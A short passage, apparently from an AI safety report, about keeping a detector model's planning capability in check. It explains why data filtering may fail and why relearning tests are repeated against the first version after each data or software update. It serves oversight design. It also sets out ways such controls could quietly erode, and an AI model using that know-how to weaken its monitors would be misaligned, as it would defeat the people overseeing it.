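Filtering may not hold up as well for planning, because ordinary documents are full of plans. A routine update with new court cases, company histories and investigators' logs would also teach planning, even if everyone considered the data harmless. Each update might add too little to notice, so the developer would have to repeat the relearning test after every update and compare the result with the first version of the detector. Comparing it only with the previous version could hide a slow change.

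Updates to the surrounding software need the same attention. A new release might let the detector retain information from earlier cases or call other models, and a test of the weights alone would miss the change.
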